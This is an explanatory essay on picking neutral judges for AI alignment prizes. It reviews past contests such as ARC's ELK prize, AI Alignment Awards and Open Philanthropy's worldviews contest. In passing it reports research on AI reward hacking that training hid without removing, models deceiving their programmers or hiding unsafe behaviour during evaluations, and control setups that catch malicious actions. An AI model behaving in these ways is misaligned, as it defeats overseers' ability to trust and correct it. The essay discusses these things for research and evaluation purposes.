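# Choosing neutral judges for an AI alignment prize

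## What judges of an alignment prize must decide

The alignment problem is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably do what the people who design or use them intend. It is hard partly because companies train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing rules for their behaviour, so nobody can tell from the code what a system will pursue in a new situation. *The Alignment Project*, the home page of a research fund set up by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the goal in almost the same words. Older writing, above all by Eliezer Yudkowsky, speaks of Friendly AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. An AI that faithfully carries out a malicious user's wishes is aligned with that user but is not friendly in this sense. A sponsor who offers money for "a solution" therefore has to say whether the solution must produce aligned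 AI or Friendly AI.

An alignment prize is money that a sponsor promises in advance, or awards afterwards, for work that solves or advances the alignment problem. Unlike a grant, which funds work in advance on a guess about who will succeed, a prize pays for work already done. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) argues that this suits problems where the eventual winner is hard to predict, provided a valid solution is easy to verify. Alignment claims (that a method makes an AI system reliably do what people intend, or solves a stated part of that problem) are often hard to verify, and how hard depends on what the claimant submits.

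### A theorem, an experiment or an argument

Suppose a claimant submits a theorem about a formal model, of the form "if a system satisfies assumptions A, then it has property P". The judges can check the step from A to P. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, counts mathematics among the fields that people evaluate well, even without software that verifies proofs line by line. Mistakes still get through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK institute, lists compelling but false proofs among the errors that current AI models make, and a large prize would surely attract entries written with their help.

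A correct proof does not settle whether any real AI system satisfies A, or whether P amounts to doing what people intend. A claimant might prove that every agent that maximises a certain kind of reward will let its operators switch it off. The proof could be flawless and still not apply to a trained neural network, because the network may not be that kind of agent. More mathematics alone will not settle this, because the dispute is about whether the definitions fit the world. Carlsmith classes attempts to formalise notions such as agency as "conceptual research", in which evaluators cannot rely on experiment or formal checking and must judge by thinking and arguing.

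An experimental result on present systems is easier for judges to assess. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception. Each method was scored by what fraction of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score it closed. Anthropic, the developer that published the work, reports that the best method for deception also held up in a separate audit using multi-turn conversations, still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat the ideas of experienced human researchers. A judge with access to the models could rerun all of this and add tests that the claimant had never seen.

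The rerun cannot establish what the score means. According to the paper's list of limitations, its benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The tests for side effects on ability covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. Proxies can mislead badly. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training for bad intentions visible in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task) without removing it, so a judge who read only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement.

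The hardest submission to judge is an argument that a method will keep working in systems more capable than any yet built. Nobody can run the decisive test, because those systems don't exist, and once they do, it would be reckless to give one a real chance to cause a catastrophe just to see whether it would. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Extrapolating from today's results is also disputed. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK institute's fund in February 2026, it said that today's dominant methods might "turn out not to scale", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

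Judges of such an argument can still check whether it is consistent, reports its evidence correctly, and answers the known objections. They must then decide how strong the evidence is overall, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at this. They worry mainly that separate findings share assumptions. Five studies might all support a method, each with a one in five chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five mislead is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five rest on one doubtful assumption, and mislead together whenever it is false, the probability is still one in five. The studies look the same in both cases, and a judge has to work out which case applies, often with no data.

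Carlsmith still thinks human reflection gives some signal about conceptual work, and notes that philosophers often agree on which work is excellent while disagreeing about its conclusions. Such agreement would help a prize panel, but the judges could agree that an entry is the best argument anyone has produced and still be split on whether its conclusion is true, and a prize for solving alignment pays only if it is. Any claim to have solved alignment for future systems needs a conceptual argument, however many theorems and experiments support it, because someone has to explain why results about models and present systems carry over to future ones.

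### Wording and discretion

The judges' power depends on how the sponsor words the prize. OscarD sketches a prize for AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned. Entrants would have to use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions, with a stated minimum reliability and a cap on computing power. The judges would run the test and record the score, so other competent judges should reach the same verdict.

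OscarD doubts that anyone could write such terms for alignment itself, and instead suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that alignment is solved. The panel's opinion is then the winning condition, so a different panel might reach a different verdict on the same entry. The sponsor's choice of judges therefore has more influence on the outcome when the terms define success less precisely.

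Existing awards show the effect at smaller stakes. In the 2023 essay contest on AI run by the funder Open Philanthropy, the judges considered how much each entry changed their own beliefs, and the summary *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* acknowledges that another panel might have chosen different winners. Max Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, says that his awards for research on AI that accepts correction represent "only my single perspective". One person's judgment may be enough for a modest award to finished work, but it would not persuade many people to spend years on an entry.

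In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities carried out a study of large alignment prizes. It includes a paraphrased objection from Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, that outside researchers are unlikely to devote resources to a contest whose winning condition is "these five alignment researchers liked it". They need to know beforehand what a winning proposal would require. Otherwise, according to the study, the people the prize is meant to attract may never enter, or may lose faith in the decisions if they do.

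The study's estimates show why this would be expensive. Its baseline is the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million each for seven famous mathematical problems and, by its estimate, drew 7 million hours of research over about twenty years. A reasonably successful alignment prize might draw a fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours, which would add roughly 5% to all the work on AI safety up to that time. A $1 billion purse would then come to about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million purse to about $570. These are guesses from some sixteen hours of work by a self-described junior generalist, who later doubted the baseline, partly because an alignment prize would lack the prestige that the Millennium Prizes have among mathematicians. Whatever the exact figures, the sponsor is paying for other people's time, and those people decide whether to give it before they see any verdicts.

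Rethink Priorities recommends keeping the challenge close to engineering, where the answer is plainly "it worked" or "it didn't", and avoiding a giant prize for theory. The possible feats it quotes include fully reverse-engineering a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition system, and making image recognition almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without lowering its average performance. Subjects that sound as open-ended as alignment can sometimes be given clear criteria too. According to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million*, the company Discovered Materials will pay up to $400,000 for progress on cuprate superconductivity, a long-standing puzzle in physics, but only to an entry that meets specified scientific criteria. Academics helped the company choose its problems.

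Exact terms still require discretion, but it is exercised earlier, by whoever writes them. Someone must decide that reverse-engineering GoogLeNet matters for alignment, and Rethink Priorities found no consensus among alignment researchers on which questions matter most. It therefore recommends delaying a prize until there is a near-consensus among them to accept the question and a sceptic has tried to find flaws in it. OscarD also warns sponsors to expect entrants to meet a badly chosen target in ways that miss its purpose.

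Vague terms create a similar problem, because entrants study the judges to learn which phrases and assumptions please them, then optimise for looking good. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same pressure on AI systems that learn from human approval, where the mistakes that survive tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A contest with a thousand entries and one panel selects for such mistakes in much the same way, even if every entrant is honest.

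A sponsor can offer a prize for a result that can be checked but may turn out not to matter, or a prize for alignment itself, awarded on the judges' opinion. Most of the difficulty in choosing neutral judges comes with the second kind.

### Four tests of a neutral judge

"Neutral" covers several qualities that people tend to run together. A judge of an alignment claim should pass four tests.

- **No stake.** The judge gains and loses nothing by the verdict. Shares in a developer, a job there, funding from an entrant or a rival entry would each fail this test.
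- **No fixed commitment.** The judge has not already settled the disputed question. Someone without a cent at risk may have argued for ten years that no method of a certain type can work, and would find it hard to vote for one.
- **Competence.** The judge can tell a good entry from a bad one. This depends on the submission: a logician may be the right person to check a proof and have no special insight into whether its assumptions describe a trained network.
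- **Acceptability to the opposed sides.** People who disagree about the claim would each agree in advance to let this judge decide. This is a fact about them as much as about the judge.

Collin Burns's few days in government show that a person can pass some of these tests and fail others. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his competence was hardly in question. He had also given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the post, according to Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* recounts that Burns left in less than a week. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that the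 White House forced him out over his past at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter fight with the administration. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had changed its mind. If the anonymous account is right, Burns failed on acceptability even though he was competent and had given up his stock. Whether he had a fixed commitment would depend on the entry he was judging, and he probably would have one if its method grew out of his own research.

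### Two errors and their costs

However the sponsor picks them, judges can give the prize to a claimed solution that does not work (a false award) or reject one that does (a missed solution).

If only prize money depends on the verdict, a false award wastes that money and does some damage to the field's reputation. It can do more harm once developers or governments treat the award as evidence that a system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between alignment researchers knowing they have no solution and being confident in one that doesn't work. A false award pushes people from the first condition into the second. In most sciences, later work exposes such a mistake, and the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. Carlsmith points out that in ordinary AI development a failed training run wastes effort and the team tries again, whereas a flawed safety case (the structured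 argument that a system is safe enough to use) may allow no second attempt.

Failing to recognize a real solution is usually an easier mistake to correct. The claimant can publish, gather more evidence and enter again, and a developer can adopt the method without waiting for a prize committee. The main harm is delay, though it may also discourage people who conclude that good work goes unrewarded.

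The standard of proof depends on how harmful a false award would be compared with a missed solution. Let *p* be the probability, in the judges' view, that the claim is true, *F* the harm from a false award and *M* the harm from a missed solution. Making the award has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F* and refusing it has an expected harm of *pM*, so the award is the better choice only when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, *p* only has to be above one half. If a false award is 99 times as harmful, the judges should be more than 99% sure, which is roughly in the spirit of OscarD's very high bar.

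Judges may also disagree about the ratio, which depends on conditions outside the contest. A high bar makes sense if developers would wait for a method that passes it. If they plan to release more capable systems whatever the panel decides, and with weaker methods, then rejecting a sound method withholds protection when it would have been most useful, and *M* may come close to *F*. Two judges who agree on every technical detail of an entry, and even on *p*, could therefore vote differently solely because they disagree about the ratio.

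## Who judged the alignment prizes held so far

The contests on record paid for new ideas, partial strategies and, in two cases, essays about how dangerous AI is likely to be. None required a solution to alignment. No judge had to declare a system safe, so a mistaken award could do little harm. But nearly all the verdicts depended on the judges' opinions, and people soon began to argue about who should judge.

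### Judges who set the question

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) started the oldest of these contests with *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, which offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. No organisation backed them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize and had the final say. Mowshowitz and Slepnev warned entrants that the judging would be subjective, and their only criterion was that entries offer novel ideas about aligning AI that is smarter than people.

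Over 40 entries arrived in two months. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano named six winners, tripled the prize money to $15,000 and opened a second round under the same rules.

Some readers who commented on the original offer wondered what Christiano wanted, but none objected to his role. One could not tell what kind of writing the organisers were looking for and hesitated to spend time on it. Mark Xu's objection to large prizes is the same, on a larger scale. Another reader noticed that late entrants could learn from early ones, which gave anyone who wanted to win a reason to hold back, and asked Christiano to credit people whose ideas others had built on. Nobody pressed further, perhaps because a funder who gives away a few thousand dollars of his own money owes the public little explanation.

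Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran a larger contest in early 2022 on a problem it had posed itself. The problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI model to answer plain questions in line with the information it has. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show. If someone has tampered with the camera, the picture may look normal to any human even though the model has the information that something is wrong. Training might produce a model that reports the tampering, or one that predicts what a human would believe from the picture and gives that as its answer, and the human trainers could not tell the two apart.

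The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published. A counterexample is a concrete description of a world in which the strategy would produce the dishonest model. For instance, an entrant might propose to favour simple models, on the theory that honest reporting is simpler than imitating a human. ARC's list includes a world in which the AI's picture of reality is far more complicated than a human's. Translating that picture into human terms is then more complex than imitating the human, so the strategy selects the dishonest model.

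This rule constrained the judges somewhat, because to refuse the basic prize they had to point to a specific failure that the entrant could check. Entrants could also email an outline to learn whether it was likely to qualify. When ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to address it too.

ARC said that it would award prizes at its own discretion and that the rules were not fully precise. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough to ARC or took a new idea to break. ARC also announced that it doubted better training data could solve the problem, and that it would hold proposals that only penalise a model's behaviour to a higher bar. Entrants who disagreed at least knew beforehand that the judges would be harder to convince.

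According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the contest drew 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he couldn't receive it because he sat on ARC's board.

ARC was probably the best judge of whether an entry beat ARC's counterexamples. The contest did not ask anyone to judge whether those counterexamples matter for real systems, and ARC conceded that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

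### A disputed panel

In late 2022, AI Alignment Awards announced two contests with prizes of up to $100,000, though the organisers expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. One contest was about goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but pursues the wrong goal. The other was about how to build powerful AI that will let people shut it down, which is part of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. The organisers mainly wanted newcomers to the field, and a first submission needed only 500 words.

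Their website named four judges: Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge; Nate Soares, who directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. All four also advised the organisers. Langosco and Soares were each first author of one of the two papers the questions were based on.

The official rules at first described a different judging process. A reader named Lawrence found that, under these rules, about ten students would grade every essay blind and pass those with 85 points or more to about five senior researchers. Half the marks were for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem, a quarter for understanding the problem and a quarter for stating the proposal's limitations. The rules also named Open Philanthropy as the funder. The organisers replied that they had posted an old version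 by mistake, that the four named judges would decide, and that students would screen entries only if a lot came in.

By then a commenter called Jan had raised a more serious objection. He wrote that the panel "looks very weird to ML [machine learning] people". By his quick count, the four judges together had one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, and the judge with the most recognisable record was a student with ten citations. Jan did not doubt that they could judge well, but he worried that outsiders might conclude that a field with hundreds of thousands of dollars to give away could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take it seriously. He offered to suggest names.

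Sam Bowman agreed. He thought the judgments would probably be fair and the contest might produce good work, but that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small, insular community would together look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He expected the damage to offset a good part of the benefit.

Bowman was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. He admitted that it raised some of the same concerns, but said it had a more precise and partly quantifiable rubric, a larger and more diverse panel, and additional outside reviewers, which he thought reduced the problem at least partially. The subject made this easier, because anyone with access to the models can run a proposed task and see whether scores fall as the models grow. The judges' opinion therefore matters mainly for whether the task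 is important. The same is true of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition, with money from Schmidt Sciences, offered $250,000 for new benchmarks about AI risk and gave three entries $50,000 each.

The organisers of AI Alignment Awards answered that they had chosen judges for their ability to evaluate these two problems, which few people had thought about in depth. They considered the panel reasonably but not extremely well credentialed, and thought that was fine. They added that several machine-learning people had seen the plans before the launch and had not called them extremely weird, and that established researchers were not the main audience. They agreed that measurable criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal, but said that nobody had yet defined problems such as corrigibility precisely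 enough to allow such criteria.

Jan was unconvinced. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his own lab, if they looked up the judges and answered honestly, would say the prize suggested that the field knew little about machine learning or was dismissive of ordinary science. He added that the feedback the organisers had gathered might change his mind, depending on who had given it, and that he had singled out the panel because it seemed easy to fix.

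Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility and regarded its technical side as mostly solved, raised a different objection. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment. He said this had become a minority opinion among AI safety researchers, and he wondered what would happen to more modest proposals not based on it. He also thought it strange to expect progress from 500-word essays that students would read first. He said that calling the result a research contest might offend actual researchers, and then volunteered to join the panel.

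Akash, one of the organisers, explained that the 500 words were a first step, after which promising entrants would often submit something longer. He thanked Holtman for offering to judge, asked about his background, and said the organisers would review the offer with their advisers. Four of the five advisers named in the announcement were the existing judges, so the panel Holtman wanted to balance would have advised on whether to admit him.

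One or two respected professors as judges could have satisfied Jan and Bowman, whatever those professors believed about alignment. They would have helped Holtman only if at least one of them rejected the need for a scientific revolution. The organisers replied that their judges knew the problems best. That answers neither complaint, because the people who had thought hardest about corrigibility were also the most likely to have settled views on it. This applied to Holtman too, who had written some of the solutions he considered successful.

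The contest received 118 submissions. In July 2023 AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000, and published judges' comments on the seven winners. The critics had objected to the panel before it announced any result, so their complaints are evidence of how the panel looked from outside, but not that it chose badly.

### Paying to have one's mind changed

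In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for analysis that would change its assumptions about AI. It was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on those assumptions. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any human job as cheaply as people can) at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If AGI came by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential.

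The fund would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved the last figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered smaller sums for the new standard statement or standard critique of a position, and for other useful work. According to a footnote, the probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily those of his colleagues, so the largest prizes depended on how much an analysis changed his beliefs.

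With a scoring rule like this, the judge's starting probability determines how strong each side's evidence must be. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85. To bring Beckstead down to 3%, or 3 to 97, an entrant needs evidence about 5.7 times more likely if there will be no catastrophe than if there will be one. To bring him up to 75%, or 3 to 1, an entrant needs evidence 17 times more likely if there will be a catastrophe than if there won't. An entrant who thought the fund was too worried could therefore win the same $1.5 million with evidence a third as strong. The fund may not have intended this, but it follows from the numbers it published.

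The Future Fund expected entrants to doubt its impartiality. Beckstead said people could reasonably suspect that a funder who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on an area would be unwilling to admit a mistake. The fund therefore added a second panel, made up of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose the panelists, who would decide independently of the fund. The fund described them as a lay jury of smart and impartial people. Their forecasting record covers only fairly short-term questions.

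If the superforecasters thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant would get $200,000 or more, with at most one such award for each of the three probabilities. The superforecasters could also add smaller prizes, but they could not cancel an award, so their review did not protect the public against an undeserved one. They would read only a selection of the entries that had received nominations or many upvotes, mostly on forums whose users largely shared the fund's interests, so they might never see an entry from an outsider whom those users ignored.

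The arrangement never got a proper test because FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was still open. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. In a 2026 proposal, OscarD therefore advises sponsors to hold prize money in an organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

Open Philanthropy (2023) revived the idea on a smaller scale, with $225,000 for six essays on when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Entrants could submit work they had begun for the Future Fund's contest. After a blind screening removed entries not made in good faith, a panel of Open Philanthropy employees chose at least 24 finalists and then the winners. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. Employees and their immediate families could not enter.

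The panel was anonymous to discourage entrants from writing for one judge's beliefs, a problem in every subjective contest. But anonymity also means that outsiders can't check who the judges are or what they have said in public. Open Philanthropy partly made up for this by publishing the range of the panel's probability estimates, which ran from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for a catastrophe if AGI came by 2070.

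That range makes "how far a judge's beliefs changed" hard to interpret. Evidence that favours safety by a factor of 2.3, about what it would have taken to move Beckstead from 15% to 7%, would move a judge who starts at 50% to 30%, and a judge who starts at 5% to about 2%. Both would have learned the same thing from the essay, but the first would have moved twenty percentage points and the second three.

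In September 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded two essays $50,000 each, two $37,500 each and two $25,000 each. According to the summary *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and sometimes valued an essay for clearly stating a view they rejected. Open Philanthropy also asked readers not to take the winners' topics as a sign of its priorities.

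### Sponsors or outsiders

When Open Philanthropy announced its contest, a commenter asked for a broader panel, arguing that Open Philanthropy's staff held strong and unusual views about AI and that the results would be more credible if the judges represented the whole field. The organiser replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because it wanted entries that would update its own thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view.

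Others in the discussion defended this decision. One said that if the panel included a social conservative, an entrant might win with arguments that appealed to her but not to Open Philanthropy, which would then have paid for nothing it could use. Another pointed out that hardly any organisation would let a board of outsiders tell it to abandon one of its main activities. If Open Philanthropy kept the right to disagree, it would have to weigh the outsiders' arguments itself, and the contest already gave it arguments to weigh.

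The critics replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling are not always compelling. They cited a growing view among social scientists that like-minded groups deliberate badly, particularly groups whose members choose to join and talk mostly online. They also said that a foundation trying to advance a science would ordinarily put one or two of its own people on the panel, fill the other seats with respected researchers and practitioners, and allow at least six months for original work. Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgment of a more diverse group, if that group was more likely to be right.

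The organiser conceded that most submissions would probably come from people who already shared Open Philanthropy's basic outlook, and that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who did not, because they were unfamiliar with that person's style of argument. Open Philanthropy was trying to address this in a separate project, working directly with people who disagreed with it about AI risk to identify exactly what they disagreed about.

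Both sides are right about different contests. Only the sponsor can judge whether an essay has changed its mind, but it is a poor judge of whether the change was for the better, and the critics are right that agreement among colleagues adds little evidence. This was tolerable for Open Philanthropy's purpose because the poor judging might harm only its own decisions. The Future Fund took the same position, and Beckstead wrote that it did not mean its verdicts to be authoritative for anyone else.

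The judges of a prize for solving alignment would have to claim the authority that both funders disclaimed. Developers, governments and the public might rely on the verdict, and they would learn little from whether the sponsor was personally persuaded. The sponsor may also have a financial stake in the companies concerned. OscarD notes that if AI company employees endowed a major prize, clear criteria and independent outside judges would reduce the damage to its reputation, though he thinks some suspicion would remain.

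### One judge in 2026

His billion-dollar prize was still a proposal in July 2026. The alignment prizes open that year were much smaller, and one set of them had a single judge. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) planned at least $200,000 in awards for the year. About half was for prizes for work already done, with $40,000 to be awarded at the end of September and at least $60,000 in mid-December. Peter McCluskey donated money to launch the fund. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, manages it without pay and looks for deserving work himself, so nobody has to apply. Lightcone Infrastructure, which houses the fund, has to approve every award.

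Harms will not give money to himself, his family or anyone currently at MIRI, regardless of merit. He says that work need not agree with his theory of corrigibility and that he welcomes arguments for rival theories. He also says that theoretical work too esoteric for "someone like Joe Carlsmith" is unlikely to win funding, as is work that does not fit how companies build AI today.

Harms also works alone when he awards grants rather than prizes. The Corrigibility Research Fund received over 100 applications by August and gave eight grants totalling $132,000. In the fund's *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms explains that he rated each application and then asked Anthropic's model Claude for a second rating. The two ratings matched 73% of the time. He doesn't make much of this, because most applications were weak and rating every one "Not Promising" would have matched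 his ratings more often.

Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in about a fifth of cases. After another look, Harms adopted Claude's view in about 13% of all cases and kept his own in about 7%, so even a rough second opinion changed a fair number of his judgments. But Claude was not an independent judge, because it worked from a draft of Harms's criteria and could sometimes see how he had replied to an applicant. When he thought it had missed something important, he also added to the criteria and ran it again. A check like this can catch carelessness, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake in the criteria.

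Harms shares some of the concerns that critics of AI Alignment Awards raised. He writes that he often learns more from an applicant's track record than from the application, but that relying on it steers money to people who are already well known and makes the field insular. Publishing his opinions helps honest applicants, but also people who only want to sound as if they agree with him.

The UK government's Alignment Project, which gives grants, has involved more people. AISI lists expert advisers who guide the project's direction and research focus, including Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, and Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research. A researcher can look up the advisers' publications before deciding whether to trust the fund.

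### The record in one table

The table leaves out the Inverse Scaling Prize and SafeBench, where entrants submitted tests that others could run.

| Contest | Who decided | What could win | Money on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | Christiano, the funder, with two organisers | Novel ideas about alignment | $5,000 in all | Six winners shared $15,000 |
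| ELK prize (2022) | ARC, which had posed the problem | A strategy that only a new counterexample could break | Up to $50,000 each | $274,000 paid, no prize above $20,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) | Four alignment researchers, two of whom had written the papers behind the questions | Progress on either of two set problems | Up to $100,000 each | Seven final prizes, none above $16,000 |
| Future Fund worldview prize (2022) | The fund, with superforecasters who could add awards | Mainly a large change in Beckstead's probabilities | Up to $1.5 million each | Fund collapsed, payment very unlikely |
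| Open Philanthropy worldviews contest (2023) | Anonymous panel of its employees | Changing the judges' beliefs or clarifying concepts | $225,000 in all | Six winners |
| Corrigibility Research Fund prizes (2026) | Harms, subject to Lightcone's approval | Excellent corrigibility research | At least $100,000 in all | Second set of awards due in December |

The sponsor or the organisers picked the judges in almost every case, and people with opposed views about alignment never chose them jointly. The superforecasters come closest to an exception, since an outside company was to select them, but the prize lost its funding before their opinion could affect the result.

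ARC and AI Alignment Awards each advertised a top prize without promising that anyone would win it. ARC's largest award was two-fifths of the advertised sum, and AI Alignment Awards' largest was about a sixth. The entries may not have been good enough to earn more. However, the judges alone decided what deserved the full amount, so a disappointed entrant could not tell whether the entry was weak or the judges were cautious.

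The conflict-of-interest rules all keep out entrants who are close to the judges. ARC turned down a member of its own board, Open Philanthropy excluded its staff and their families, and Harms excludes his colleagues. None of the announcements includes a rule for when a judge should step aside, even though Soares and Langosco were judging answers to questions framed in their own papers.

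## Finding competent judges when experts hold opposed views

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI safety "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place". He argued that paying accomplished people from other fields $5 million each would not help, because they could not tell good work from bad. The funders couldn't either, unless he stood over their shoulders and evaluated everything. He had slightly more hope for a promise to pay well for good work after it was done. A prize makes that promise, but it needs judges who can recognise good work.

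Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), agreeing that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on its key difficulties. But he thought people could check alignment research, even research done by AI systems, because checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field.

Either man would seem an obvious judge for a large alignment prize, and on many entries they would probably vote against each other.

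### Disagreements that would change a vote

If an entrant submitted a training method that removes deception from today's models and still works on a larger one, as the best method in Anthropic's experiment did, Yudkowsky would give the result little weight. He argues in the MIRI list that developers can train an AI for alignment only while it is too weak to do serious harm, so the effects of that training have to survive a jump to conditions where a failure is fatal. He also argues that many problems will not appear before the jump. One is that an AI may make its behaviour look better to fool its programmers. If problems appear one after another and this one comes about midway, about half of them will appear only after the AI has begun to deceive, when researchers can no longer take its behaviour at face value.

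Christiano separates two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky conflates. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but denies that they can't learn from experiments before then. In his view, developers keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so an alignment method never has to keep working across one huge jump in capability. Researchers can also study deception in advance, and if they solve it, they can go on to the problems that come after it. He concedes that researchers won't get clear evidence about which experiments are good analogies for the real case.

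In a later online discussion with Yudkowsky, a more optimistic researcher proposed running experiments to learn when deception arises and to find training methods that avoid it. A critic answered that after training against deception, you mostly won't know whether you have removed it or only the sign that gave it away. The researcher suggested training against one detection tool and checking the result with a different one. A judge could require entrants to do the same, which would expose some bad methods, though a system that could fool both tools would still pass.

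The camps also disagree about whether alignment needs a new science. Yudkowsky thinks that a fairly simple structure explains why general intelligence works and that nothing comparable exists for alignment. He wrote that nobody has a general idea how to use current training methods to give a system a particular inner goal, or how to verify that it is there. Others who want new foundations add that checking work is easy only in fields with a sound mathematical description of their subject, and that alignment has no such description. Christiano expects more from ordinary research and development. He argues that researchers can already experiment on toy versions of alignment failures and work toward standards for understanding neural networks that they cannot yet meet, and that society has so far put very little effort into the problem.

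One judge could therefore see an entry that makes an existing training method much more reliable as part of the solution, while another could see it as a patch that will break as soon as it matters. An entrant might not be able to find out how to satisfy the second judge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They want to answer critics who say their work at the company Mechanize will destroy the world, but they find no standard argument to respond to and no text that unifies the AI safety community, although Yudkowsky is a central figure in it.

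Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify may explain many of his other views. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the writer substitutes that assumption into their own views and ends up mostly agreeing with him. If this explanation is right, a sponsor could predict many of a candidate judge's votes by asking only whether they think solutions are generally easy to verify. However, the explanation is one person's guess, and the writer does not claim to present the position as Christiano would.

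Whether checking a solution is easier than producing one depends on what has to be checked. One participant in this debate offered a counterexample from computing, where anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Another replied that judges never need such a general method, because they only have to decide whether the particular proposal in front of them works.

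Alignment claims can be very hard to judge because they are usually claims that something will not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. One successful run proves that a system can write a working program. To show with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs, a judge needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a rate below once in a million, the judge needs about 3 million. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when tested. Navaie doubts both assumptions, since a general-purpose system can meet an effectively unlimited range of situations and may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation.

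Christiano's rule therefore holds better for bad entries than for good ones. A judge needs only one clear failure to reject a method, and ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge made good use of this. Accepting a method, however, may take more evidence than anyone can collect.

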